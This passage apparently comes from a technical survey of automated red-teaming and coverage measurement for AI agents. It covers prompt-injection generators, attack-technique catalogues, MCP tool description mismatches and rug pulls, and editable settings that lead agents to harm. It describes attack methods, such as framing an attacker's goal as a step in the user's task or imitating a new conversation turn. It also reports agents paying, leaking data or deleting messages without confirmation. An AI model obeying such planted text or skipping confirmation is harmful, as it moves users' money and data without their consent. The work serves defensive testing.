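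Removing the behaviour graph reduced ASPIRE's success rate to 0.0% in all seven environments. This doesn't show how much the configuration contributes, because the graph holds the results of earlier tests as well as the tool map. ASPIRE also uses it to compile the lists from which both models choose, so removing it takes away most of the instructions about what to try next. SIRAJ has no route graph, yet about half of its unrevised tests succeeded on older models, so a graph is not always essential. Keeping the initial graph but no longer updating it would be a more informative experiment.

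The test of the two roles is easier to interpret.

| Version of ASPIRE | ASR per test | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit model alone had a higher success rate than the explore model but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities, so a builder who chose between them by success rate would pick the one that misses more vulnerabilities.

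### A comparison with the same tasks and goals

Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They tested VeriGrey on all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks, with the benchmark's own goals, locations and success checks. For each user task, VeriGrey could run the agent up to 100 times to reach as many attacker goals as possible. They gave the same number of runs and the same starting texts to a simpler attacker, which they wrote themselves and modelled on AgentVigil, whose code was not public.

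VeriGrey differs from the simpler attacker in two main ways. It records which tools the agent calls and in what order, and keeps a failed attack for further revision if it produced a new sequence. It also gives its rewriting model the user's request, so that the planted text can present the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. For the office assistant, the model might write that tomorrow's meeting cannot go ahead until someone pays for the room.

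The table shows the share of goals reached at least once on an agent built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. AgentDojo rates each goal's difficulty by the number of steps and the sensitivity of the action.

| Attacker | Easy | Medium | Hard | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler attacker | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |
| VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| VeriGrey without tool sequences | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
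| VeriGrey without the link to the user's task | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |

Linking the planted request to the user's task mattered most, and it helped at every level of difficulty. Tool sequences helped mainly with hard goals, where they doubled the success rate, probably because an agent may accept the planted request but fail to carry it out, and the sequence shows how far it got. VeriGrey's overall lead was smaller on other models, at 10.6 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.1 on Qwen3 235B.

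The experiment still doesn't measure the value of the declared configuration, because the user's task and the agent's tool calls are facts about a particular run, and neither version of the attacker received the tool list as a separate advantage. It does show that an attacker can gain a lot even when it can't choose easier tasks or goals.

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences on a third of the tasks. The most effective was a tool filter, which removes routes by prompting the model before each run to list the tools the user's request needs, then disabling the rest. It reduced the share of goals reached from 69.7% to 17.4%, while repeating the user's request after every tool call reduced it only to 65.2%. The filter had little effect on ordinary work. Without attacks, the agent completed 81.7% of user tasks with the filter and 85.0% without it. For the office assistant, the filter would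 disable the payment tool during a request to summarise mail, but a request to settle open bills would keep that tool on and leave the routes into pay invoice open.

VeriGrey reached nine of ten goals in a separate test on Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, and the simpler attacker reached six. VeriGrey missed the goal of scheduling a program that would repeatedly download and run an attacker's code. Gemini CLI often tried to comply, but the scheduling software was missing and the goal didn't include installing it. Rewording the attack could not help much without adding that step.

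Another way to use unfinished attacks is to measure how far they got. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) gives each attacker goal a reference sequence of tool calls and scores an attack by the share of the sequence the agent completes. One banking attack requires the agent to look up scheduled payments and then make two transfers, because a single transfer would exceed the limit. If the agent only looks up the payments, the score is one third. Zhu and Yang used these scores to train an attacking model.

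In AgentDojo's Slack environment, the trained model had an attack success rate of 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the next-best automatic method. The user tasks and goals were again the same for every method. But the Slack test set had only 16 scenarios, and the target was Qwen3-4B, a small model, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

### Graphs built from tool descriptions

*X-AgentRed* plans for missing steps from the start. A language model reads each tool's description and lists the conditions for using it, its effects and the harm it could cause. The program draws an arrow from one tool to another if an effect of the first can meet a condition of the second. For example, creating a document meets the sharing tool's condition that a document exists. Reading a document would not meet a condition that the agent has permission to share it.

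The graph greatly reduces the number of tool combinations to consider. The simulated setting had 914 tools in 30 services, which gives about 835,000 ordered pairs, and arrows connect 29,367 of these pairs, or 3.5%. To choose a route, X-AgentRed starts from a tool that could cause a particular harm and follows arrows backwards at random. It then writes a harmless user request and creates a set of simulated accounts in which that route could lead to the harm.

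In one published case, the user asked the agent to resolve a billing dispute and send a summary to the billing team. The route had twelve steps across four services and ended with the agent posting the customer's personal and payment details to a Slack channel shared with an outside debt collector. The disclosure was accidental. Planted instructions are only one of twelve causes of harm that X-AgentRed considers, so its results do not measure resistance to prompt injection.

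*X-AgentRed* compares the system with STAC, in which a language model proposes the tool sequences itself, and TRACE, which breaks harmful tasks into smaller parts. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four agents. A scenario counted as harmful only if two judging models agreed.

| Method | Harmful scenarios | Tools used at least once |
|---|---|---|
| X-AgentRed | 19.2% | 41.5% |
| STAC | 10.5% | 13.9% |
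| TRACE | 2.7% | 23.7% |

X-AgentRed's rate ranged from 7.6% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The judges often disagreed. On GPT-5.6 Sol, both judges found harm in 19.6% of scenarios, and at least one found harm in 50.0%.

The first of X-AgentRed's five rounds gives a better idea of how much a graph helps than ASPIRE's ablation does. In that round, the graph came from the tool descriptions alone. The round produced harm in 33 of 200 scenarios (16.5%), compared with STAC's overall rate of 10.5%. Feedback from earlier scenarios then raised X-AgentRed's overall rate only to 19.2%, which suggests that most of its lead over STAC does not depend on that feedback.

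However, the methods did not get equal effort. Agents made an average of 23.2 tool calls per scenario with X-AgentRed, 7.8 with STAC and 3.3 with TRACE. The extra calls also gave X-AgentRed more chances to use different tools. X-AgentRed and STAC could write follow-up requests based on what the agent did, while TRACE could not. These follow-ups seem to matter a great deal, since both judges found harm in the agent's response to the opening request in only 1.1% of X-AgentRed's scenarios. A builder who copies the method but sends only one request per test would probably find much less harm.

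### Graphs built from earlier runs

*T-MAP* (2026) builds its graph from the agent's actions, recording whether each step from one tool call to the next worked and why. The attacking model can look up which steps tend to succeed and avoid those that keep failing. The attacker is a malicious user who gives the agent harmful requests, so T-MAP does not test planted content either.

T-MAP sorts its attacks into a grid of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of persuasion, and keeps the best attack found for each of the 64 cells. To improve a cell, it takes a successful attack from elsewhere in the grid, analyzes why that attack succeeded and the current one failed, and uses the graph to help write a new attack. After 300 attacks on an agent built on GPT-5-mini, the final attack fully achieved the intended harm in 57.8% of cells, averaged over five sets of tools. The best competing method, which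 also reused successful attacks but did not use the trajectories, reached 32.5%. Both figures count only the best attack in each cell, so the share of all 300 attacks that succeeded could be much lower.

In a separate test, removing the graph lowered the share of successful cells from 58.4% to 45.7%. Refusals rose only slightly, from 11.9% to 13.1%, but the share of attacks that ended in tool errors rose from 11.0% to 20.1%. The graph therefore helped mainly by steering attacks towards tool calls that work, and did little to reduce refusals. This is consistent with VeriGrey, where tool sequences helped most with hard goals.

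The graph may be more useful when an agent connects to several services, where longer routes give an attacker more to try. *T-MAP* reports tests on three such combinations, including one of Gmail, a tool for running code and a file system. Of the distinct tool sequences that T-MAP produced there, 46.3% crossed from one service to another, compared with 14 to 23% for the other methods. But most methods were refused more often and succeeded less often than with a single service. Longer routes also have more steps at which the agent can refuse or make a mistake.

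## Measuring what the tests cover

In ASPIRE's experiments, the search that kept returning to known weaknesses had a higher success rate than the one that looked for new weaknesses, but it found far fewer vulnerabilities. A success rate covers only the tests someone ran, so to judge it, a builder also has to know which parts of the agent and which ways of wording an attack the tests left out.

### Two kinds of coverage

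Configuration coverage measures how many of an agent's tools, data sources, harmful outcomes and routes between them the tests exercise. Technique coverage measures how many distinct ways of constructing an attack text the tests have tried, or how many have succeeded. For example, claiming to speak for the employee's manager and writing the request in another language are two different techniques. Damianakis and Psounis catalogue 34 techniques in PIAtlas and count five in AgentDojo's generic attack.

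The table compares four possible test sets for the office assistant, which has twelve routes from outside content to harm.

| Test set | Tests | Routes | Techniques tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generic wording on every route | 12 | 12 of 12 | 5 of 34 |
| Every technique, always in an email that asks for another email | 34 | 1 of 12 | 34 of 34 |
| Every technique once, spread over all routes | 34 | 12 of 12 | 34 of 34 |
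| Every technique on every route | 408 | 12 of 12 | 34 of 34 |

The first set has full configuration coverage but almost no technique coverage, and the second set is the reverse. The 34 tests spread over all routes have full coverage on both measures, but they include only one in twelve of the possible combinations. If the assistant's only weakness is to a fake system message that asks for a payment and is placed in a calendar invitation, those 34 tests will probably miss it.

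Coverage also depends on whether a technique counts when it is tried or only when it succeeds. A builder hopes to try all 34 techniques and see none succeed. Researchers who compare attackers want many techniques to succeed, and Damianakis and Psounis count a technique only if it succeeded at least once. A score of zero on their measure can mean either that the agent is perfectly secure or that the attacker made little effort.

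### What the percentage is a share of

Three tests, one from each of the office assistant's outside sources to the send email tool, cover all three sources, but only one of the four harmful tools and three of the twelve routes. A builder could truthfully report coverage of 100% or 25%, depending on what they counted. Similarly, ASPIRE reached nearly all the tools that read content, but its successful attacks used little more than half of the tools that can change something.

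All of these percentages are shares of what the builder declared. Suppose the read email tool also loads images linked in a message, but its description doesn't mention this. An attacker might get the assistant to put private data into an image address, and the data would leave without any call to a sending tool. The tests could exercise all eight tools and all twelve routes and still miss this leak, because the builder didn't declare that the tool loads images.

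A technique coverage score depends on how many techniques the catalogue lists. PIAtlas lists 34. If researchers added six more, an attacker who had succeeded with 31 of the original 34 would drop from 91% to 78% with the same attacks. PIAtlas also lists techniques one at a time, while collected attack texts typically combine three. Its 34 techniques are divided into 132 sub-techniques, which form 8,646 possible pairs. A tester who tries all 132 individually covers the whole catalogue, but only 1.5% of a list that also includes the pairs.

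### Auditing a test set with safety rules

Nobody can list every situation in which an agent might do harm, so the share that a test set covers cannot be calculated. *Who Tests the Testers?* instead uses a system called SafeAudit to estimate whether the lessons from an existing test set would prevent failures in new situations.

SafeAudit starts by generating new situations. A language model writes 25 patterns, each a sequence of tool calls with a step where something goes wrong, and turns each pattern into 20 concrete cases, for 500 in all. In one example, a user asks the agent to send the quarterly financial figures to the billing head. The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor with similar titles, and the agent sends the confidential file to whichever is listed first.

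The audit then works as follows.

1. A language model turns each case in the existing benchmark into a safety rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" and is specific enough to prevent that failure.
2. A program selects the rule that makes the most benchmark cases safe, then the rule that fixes the most of those remaining, and so on. People remove duplicates. Between 7 and 20 rules remain for each environment, and together they stop all of the benchmark's own cases.
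3. The researchers add the rules to the agent's system prompt in sequence and run the new cases. Whenever a judging model finds the agent's behaviour safe, that case drops out.
4. The cases that are still unsafe at the end, divided by all generated cases, give the uncovered rate.

Suppose the office assistant's existing tests include one in which it pays the same bill twice. The rule based on that test might require it to check whether a bill has already been paid. That rule would not help the assistant distinguish two suppliers with the same name, so if it pays the wrong one, the case counts as uncovered.

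The researchers audited three benchmarks in four environments each. The table gives the average uncovered rate over the four environments for agents built on three older models.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60.3% | 59.1% | 19.6% |
| AgentHarm | 15.9% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| ToolSafety | 60.0% | 22.3% | 22.3% |

*Who Tests the Testers?* concludes that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns uncovered. The 36 results average about 31%, but every AgentHarm result is below 20%.

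These rates are also shares of the generated cases, so they depend on the generator. A rate of 60% doesn't mean that the benchmark misses 60% of the ways an agent can fail. The researchers repeated the audit with 500 cases from a simple prompt and 500 from an adapted version of SIRAJ. In Agent-SafetyBench's health environment with GPT-4o-mini, the uncovered rate was 20.2% with the simple prompt, 21.8% with SIRAJ and 69.6% with SafeAudit. SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of the 36 comparisons, but its generator is instructed to discard patterns that a simple rule would block, which raises the rate.

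The uncovered rate also depends heavily on the agent's model. On Agent-SafetyBench's email environment, it was 45.0% for Qwen3-32B and 9.8% for GPT-5. Some of the generated cases would never have fooled GPT-5, with or without the rules, and they lower its rate. Llama 3.1 8B's low score on the same benchmark may instead reflect its difficulty completing tasks. It completed only 56 to 72% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84 to 92% for GPT-4o-mini, and an agent that can't finish a task often can't finish the harmful version either.

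An uncovered case may not be new, because a model may ignore a rule that does apply. The researchers therefore also classified each uncovered case by the kind of mistake, the stage at which it occurred and the detail that separated the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of these cases differed from everything in the benchmark on at least one of the three. In one such case, which is close to the office assistant's job, the agent replied to the correct invoice email but took the payment link from a different, forwarded thread, although the user had told it to use the link in the same email.

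The rate is also rather unstable. Using a different judging model lowered SafeAudit's email result from 56.4% to 45.8%, and shuffling the order of the rules produced standard deviations of 5 to 9 points. The ranking of the generators was more stable, with SafeAudit ahead of the simple prompt under both judges. The rules lowered completion of ordinary tasks by only 4 to 8 points.

A builder can use the same procedure to compare two test sets for one agent, as long as the generated cases, model and judge stay the same. If the office assistant still acts unsafely in 40% of the new cases with rules from the first set, but in only 15% with rules from the second, the second set is more useful for preventing those failures. The builder can also use the remaining unsafe cases to decide what to add.

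### Sweeping a catalogue of attack techniques

SafeAudit varies what goes wrong, and most of its cases contain no attack text. AutoPI, built by Damianakis and Psounis, keeps each AgentDojo scenario unchanged and varies the wording of the attack. Its catalogue sorts techniques into six classes by what they change about the planted text.

| What the attack text changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
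|---|---|---|---|
| Its force as an instruction | Overriding earlier instructions | 7 | 26 |
| Its apparent source | Imitating a status message from the software | 5 | 14 |
| How legible it is | Encoding the request or switching language | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | Claiming authority or urgency | 7 | 32 |
| The situation | Presenting the action as part of a story | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response | Telling the agent how its answer must begin | 3 | 18 |

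The generator takes the user's task and the attacker's goal as input, but not the system prompt. AutoPI's main version works on one scenario at a time and stops at the first success.

1. It plants AgentDojo's generic attack as the seed.
2. For each of the 132 sub-techniques, a language model writes one short line that uses that sub-technique to request the attacker's goal. It sees the document that will contain the line, so that it can match the style.
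3. If a line fails, the same language model reads the trajectory and reports why. The agent might have ignored the line as data, for example, or flagged it as out of place.
4. The generator uses that diagnosis to write up to three new variants of each failed line, keeping the sub-technique.

The maximum is 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario. One version omits the variants, which lowers the maximum to 133. Another skips the catalogue and uses all its attempts to rewrite the seed.

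Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques in each successful text, with the attacker's identity hidden. A technique counted if at least two runs found it. The count included only the first success in each scenario.

### More successes or more techniques

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with two attackers trained in advance. PIMiner builds a library of strategies by practising on a target, which here was the same model and benchmark used in the test. Climbing the Hill uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against a series of increasingly resistant models. The table shows the results on AgentDojo for an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B.

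| Attacker | Attempts (k) | ASR@k | Techniques that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's generic attack | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, sweep only | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| AutoPI, sweep and variants | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |

The numbers of attempts differ because the researchers allowed each attacker at most as much computation as AutoPI's full sweep, including any training. An AutoPI attempt takes about 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor, and a PIMiner attempt takes about 14.5 seconds. The technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs with 100 attempts per scenario, so the limit on computation doesn't explain their lower coverage by leaving them too few attempts.

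The remaining competing method, AutoDojo, also succeeded with 21 techniques. It doesn't support the Workspace environment. In the other three environments, it broke 62.2% of scenarios with about three times its share of the computing budget, while AutoPI's full sweep broke 73.6%.

With 529 attempts each, rewriting the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the full sweep broke 42.9% using 31. The seed was a good starting point because it was written for AgentDojo, and 99% of the successful rewritten texts still used at least one of the seed's techniques. All 20 techniques had appeared by the hundredth attempt, and later attempts broke more scenarios without adding new techniques. The sweep had found 24 techniques by that point and found seven more afterward.

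Climbing the Hill had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of these methods, so it is the right choice for finding out how many scenarios are breakable. But more than 99% of its successful texts claimed some authority, and 95% appealed to an obligation. If a builder added a filter that caught false claims of authority, repeating the test might produce almost no successes. Six techniques, including encoding, switching language and fiction, worked only for AutoPI, and three worked only for the other methods.

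The agent may still be vulnerable to a technique that never succeeded in the sweep. AutoPI tries techniques on each scenario in a fixed order, starting with those its designers thought most promising, and stops when one succeeds. Most obfuscation techniques come near the end, so AutoPI had already broken many scenarios before reaching them. A builder who wants to know which techniques work on the office assistant should let the sweep continue after a success.

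### Measuring with the catalogue that wrote the attacks

AutoPI writes its attacks from the PIAtlas catalogue, and Damianakis and Psounis then use the same catalogue to measure variety. A system that works from a catalogue will tend to score well against it. Techniques missing from the catalogue don't count toward an attacker's score.

Labelling the text alone removes part of this problem, because AutoPI gets credit for a technique only if it appears in the text. In 78% of the scenarios that the sweep broke, at least one successful text used the technique assigned to the generator. In the rest, the labelling models found only other techniques in the successful texts.

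The number of successes also affects coverage. When Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's tests to the size of a static benchmark, most of its lead disappeared. Climbing the Hill had about twice as many successes as AutoPI's sweep and still covered fewer techniques, so sample size can't explain that gap. But the comparison gets closer with equal samples. The average number of techniques among 98 successes from each attacker was as follows.

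| Attacker | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep and variants | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 |
| Climbing the Hill | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | 14.9 |

The sweep's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5. PIMiner's texts combine more techniques than AutoPI's short lines, so each success adds more to the count, which favours PIMiner in a small sample. On the harder scenarios that the generic attack doesn't break, the sweep's lead was larger, at 26.0 techniques to 20.8 in samples of 132.

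The order reversed in IPI Arena, where PIMiner used an average of 16.9 techniques in eight successes, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI's sweep 8.8. Eight successes are probably too few to compare coverage, because PIMiner also leads on AgentDojo at that sample size, but AutoPI has overtaken it by the time the sample reaches 60. IPI Arena has only 41 scenarios, of which AutoPI broke 14, PIMiner 16 and Climbing the Hill 15.

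The researchers also measured variety without the catalogue. They masked the attacker's goal in each text, used a language model to convert the texts to lists of numbers, and calculated how far apart the lists were. Over all AgentDojo scenarios, the texts from AutoPI's sweep and PIMiner were about equally varied when measured with one model, and PIMiner's were more varied when measured with another. On the scenarios that the generic attack doesn't break, AutoPI's texts were more varied with both models. This supports the claim that the sweep produces real variety where the agent is harder to fool, but its advantage is less clear here than in the count of techniques, which was 31 to 22.

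### Coverage when almost nothing succeeds

Claude Haiku 5.5 is a much harder target. Damianakis and Psounis tested 97 AgentDojo scenarios on it and required all three labels to agree because so few attacks succeeded.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's generic attack | 4 of 97 | 3 | 5 |
| PIMiner | 5 of 97 | 2 | 4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 5 of 97 | 4 | 7 |
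| AutoDojo | 4 of 57 | 1 | 1 |
| AutoPI, sweep and variants | 6 of 97 | 5 | 9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | 6 of 97 | 3 | 5 |

The paper describes AutoPI's ASR as 20 to 50% higher than that of the other adaptive attackers, and its class coverage as 25 to 400% higher. The difference in ASR amounts to one or two scenarios. AutoPI starts with the generic attack, which breaks four scenarios. As many as 528 further attempts on each of the others broke only two more, and those two successes account for the four additional techniques.

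For someone judging Haiku 5.5, the failed techniques are more informative than the successful ones. The generic attack's 4.1% ASR comes from a single wording with five techniques, while the sweep's 6.2% comes after the generator tried 132 sub-techniques in every scenario where no attack succeeded. The rates are nearly the same, but the sweep is much better evidence that the model is robust. A report that gave only the number of successful techniques would make the model look worse in the sweep, with nine, than against the generic attack, with five.

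### When one technique hides behind an average

Damianakis and Psounis express the danger of omitting a technique as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which an agent survives the best possible attacker who uses only techniques from class c. If C is the set of all classes and S is the set that the tests include, then

min over S of R_c ≥ min over C of R_c

Suppose the office assistant withstands 95% of scenarios that use obfuscated text, 90% of those that use social pressure and 36% of those that use text imitating another source. A test set with only the first two classes would put its worst result at 90% instead of 36%. Damianakis and Psounis found in their earlier work on PIAtlas that the usual agent benchmarks include only two to four of the six classes.

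Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), though the model tested was Gemini 3.8 Flash. By their account, the model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios at 150 attempts. It withstood only 36% when the attacker was limited to turn injection, in which planted text imitates a new turn in the conversation. The attacker therefore succeeded in more scenarios when it had fewer options.

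An ideal attacker could never do better with fewer options, so the general search must have used too many of its attempts on other techniques. Trying turn injection once, as one item on a list of techniques, might also have missed the weakness. AutoPI tries each sub-technique at most four times per scenario, which is enough to find an attack that works easily but not to show that a technique fails. If turn injection works even occasionally on the office assistant, the builder should test that technique separately.

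Measuring coverage can also change how defences rank. In He and colleagues' experiments with ASPIRE, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate more than two other defences, MELON and Spotlighting, did. But it removed fewer of the distinct vulnerabilities than MELON, 12.5% compared with 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

Variety in wording matters less against a defence that restricts the agent's actions. Damianakis and Psounis took one successful text from each scenario that AutoPI had broken on Qwen3.6-35B and replayed it against such defences. On the 351 scenarios that all the defences supported, 7.7% of the texts worked again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. An attacker who revised the texts against each defence would probably do better. The defences also lowered completion of ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 points. If the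 office assistant can pay only approved suppliers, the builder will probably learn more from testing other ways to get the money, such as changing the list of approved suppliers, than from testing a hundred more wordings of the payment request.

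## When tests fit the declared configuration too closely

A builder can test every declared route with every known technique and still get a misleading result. Three problems can cause this, and each needs its own check: the declaration may be wrong, the agent's settings may change, or its defences may work only against the generator the builder used to develop them.

### Tools that don't match their descriptions

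Many agents get tools from outside servers over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server supplies each tool's name, description and parameters, and the protocol does not check them against the tool's code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They found that the description did not match the code in 1,907 tools (9.9%), and that 35% of servers had at least one such tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare.

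| What the description promised | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Submit an order to an exchange once the user approves | Submitted it without asking |
| Convert a PDF file on the user's own computer | Uploaded the file to an outside service |
| Repeat a message | Repeated it and added a secret key |
| Save generated code to a file | Saved it and changed the file's permissions |

The researchers' program reported that 11.2% of the tools with descriptions don't match them, but the true share is probably higher. When people checked 200 tools that the program had passed, they found five mismatches. If the same rate holds for everything it passed, the true share is about 13%, even after subtracting false alarms.

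Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, compared 10,240 whole servers with their documentation and found substantial differences in about 13% of them. The documentation for one trading server left out the functions that submit and cancel orders. A generator might still get such functions from the tool list, but a builder who copies the documentation into Promptfoo's "purpose" field would leave them out.

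A generator that reads only descriptions cannot find these faults, because it plans attacks around what the tools are supposed to do. Suppose the description of the office assistant's pay invoice tool says it asks the employee for approval, but the code doesn't. The generator might drop that route as blocked, or waste attempts trying to bypass a nonexistent approval step. If the share file tool also sends an undisclosed copy to its developer, no success check will cover it. Simulated tools can hide the problem completely. A simulated payment tool built from the description will ask for approval, so the assistant will pass a test that it would fail with the real tool.

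Reading a tool's code can reveal where it differs from the tool's description. DCIChecker, a program by Shi and colleagues, collects the code along with the functions it calls. It asks a language model whether the description and code agree, asks separately whether they disagree, and has the model settle any conflict between the two answers. On 400 tools that people had also checked, the first question alone caught 47% of the mismatches. The second alone caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure caught 97%, with 4% false alarms. A builder who only asks a model to confirm that a tool matches its description may therefore miss about half the mismatches.

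When the code isn't available because the tool runs on someone else's server, the builder can call the tool from a test account and record what it changes and, where possible, where it sends data. This also shows whether the tool works. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), only 48.8% of 400 randomly chosen servers completed the opening exchange of messages with a client. Broken tools, like invented ones, make the agent look safer than it is. The same study found that 58.8% of tools lacked the protocol's optional safety labels, so a generator can't rely on those labels to identify dangerous tools.

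### Tools that change after approval

An accurate description can also go out of date. *ETDI* (2025) defines a "rug pull" as a provider maliciously changing a tool after the user has approved it. If the tool's name and version stay the same, the user may never be asked to approve it again. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

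Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version. In 40.6% of them, a description or destination had changed between versions while the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, but the remote address of 370 servers (4.2%) had changed to a different host. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

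Changes are much less common over a single month. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days. This figure also includes servers that have published only one version. Neither study measured changes to the tools, because the registry stores a short description of each server but no tool definitions.

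Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, along with regular checks of the whole registry. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have caught about 20% of the later description changes among servers already seen. The office assistant's builder can hash the tool list at the start of each session and rerun the generator if the hash has changed. This would catch every kind of change that *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists, such as new tools, removed tools and parameters that become optional, as long as the change appears in the tool definitions.

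A hash can't detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its description stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly called 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different responses even though the researchers had kept the server versions fixed. A test result from the first week might no longer apply to those tools, though the changes don't mean anyone attacked them.

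*ProbeID* detects such changes by recording a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs, leaving out details that change every time, such as timestamps. Later, it sends the tool a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the recorded ones. In one experiment, 64 inputs were enough to catch every replaced tool except two, whose altered behaviour was not triggered by any of the stored inputs. In a separate test with a working agent, the checks reduced the number of tasks affected by replaced tools from 15 to 9 out of 16.

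A server can also behave honestly until the agent relies on it, and only then attack. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tested this kind of attack on six frontier agents and found them substantially susceptible. A builder who tests only on the day of approval would see only the honest behaviour. The paper's live-traffic monitor reduced deception-based attacks, but when a server stopped providing its service, the monitor could only detect the failure, not prevent it.

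The following table shows which faults each check can find.

| Fault | Hash of the tool list | Reading the code | Replaying test inputs | Logging network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description wrong from the start | No | Yes | No | If the fault involves sending data |
| Description changed after approval | Yes | If someone reads it again | If the responses also changed | If the tool now sends data elsewhere |
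| Behaviour changed, description unchanged | No | If someone reads it again | If an input triggers the change | If the tool now sends data elsewhere |
| Data copied elsewhere, responses unchanged | No | Yes | No | If the tool runs on the builder's machine |

Replaying inputs doesn't find a tool description that was wrong from the start, because the recorded responses already come from the faulty tool. Testing tools that can do harm also requires a test account, since checking the pay invoice tool would otherwise pay real invoices.

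### Settings that users can edit

An accurate tool list is still not enough if users can change the agent's other instructions. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, keeps its personality, memory and scheduled tasks in text files that its user can edit. Users can also install skills, files that explain how to use a particular service. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) searched for ordinary-looking settings that lead such an agent to do harm. Their tests involve no attacker or planted text, so the results measure accidental harm.

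The search works as follows.

1. It starts from a fresh installation, one skill, an ordinary task and a harmful target action, such as deleting Slack messages in bulk.
2. A language model proposes five changes, each to a single file. The changes may not request the target action or use manipulation.
3. The program runs each changed agent with simulated tools. A judging model decides whether the agent took the target action and rates the safety of the run from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). Success requires a rating of 3 or below, because otherwise the judge would also count actions that the user had authorised.
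4. If nothing succeeds, the program saves the configurations and picks one to change further. It continues for up to 25 rounds, or 125 configurations.

To decide which configuration to develop, the program gives each one a score:

h = s × log P

Here P is the judge's probability that the agent took the target action, and s is the safety rating. The logarithm is zero or negative, so the best scores are close to zero. A run with P = 50% and s = 2 scores −1.4, while one with P = 10% and s = 5 scores −11.5. The program is usually more likely to pick runs with higher scores, and would pick the first run nearly 60 times as often as the second. One time in five, it picks at random instead, which keeps it from always developing the same idea.

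Nöther and colleagues tested an agent built on the open-weight model Gemma4-31b, using the 473 most downloaded skills from a public collection and a total of 1,590 harmful actions. The search found a configuration that led to the harmful action in 39.2% of cases, and it succeeded for at least one action in 75.1% of skills. It changed an average of 2.5 files. In a smaller test on four other open-weight models, the success rate ranged from 32.5% to 75.3%.

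In one Slack test, the search added a principle encouraging the agent to tidy up without asking for confirmation, and scheduled a regular clean-up. The agent then deleted messages in bulk. Changes to the file of scheduled tasks were involved in 68.7% of all successes. During scheduled runs, the agent tended not to contact the user, so it often acted without confirmation.

A judging model rated 91.8% of the successful configurations as benign. But it checked only for manipulation and direct requests for the harmful action, so an instruction to stop asking for confirmation could be rated benign. A security reviewer would probably object to some of these configurations.

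Nöther and colleagues also tried indirect prompt injection on 309 of the actions. It succeeded for 7.8%, compared with 38.2% for CONTRA, and they concluded that a misconfigured agent is a much greater risk than one under attack from outside. The comparison doesn't establish that, because CONTRA counts an action as a success if any of up to 125 configurations leads to it. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often real users choose such a configuration.

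Passing a test in one configuration doesn't show that an agent will resist the same attack in another. Suppose an AI office assistant resists a false bill in an invitation because it always asks the employee before paying. The employee later adds an instruction not to ask about routine payments, and another to clear outstanding items every morning. The tools are the same, but the assistant may now pay the bill before anyone is at work.

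Testing each setting separately might miss this. In *CONTRA*, changing a single file was enough for only 8.3% of actions. The search may have made some unnecessary changes, but combinations clearly matter. If the office assistant has ten settings that are each on or off, there are 1,024 configurations but only 45 pairs of settings. The builder can test the pairs, starting with settings that affect confirmation or let the assistant run unattended. Building the approval step into the payment software would be safer still, because editing the assistant's instructions couldn't remove it.

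### Defences that learn the generator's habits

Builders also use successful attacks to improve the agent, by training its model or by adding rules and filters. The agent may then resist those attacks but remain vulnerable to others.

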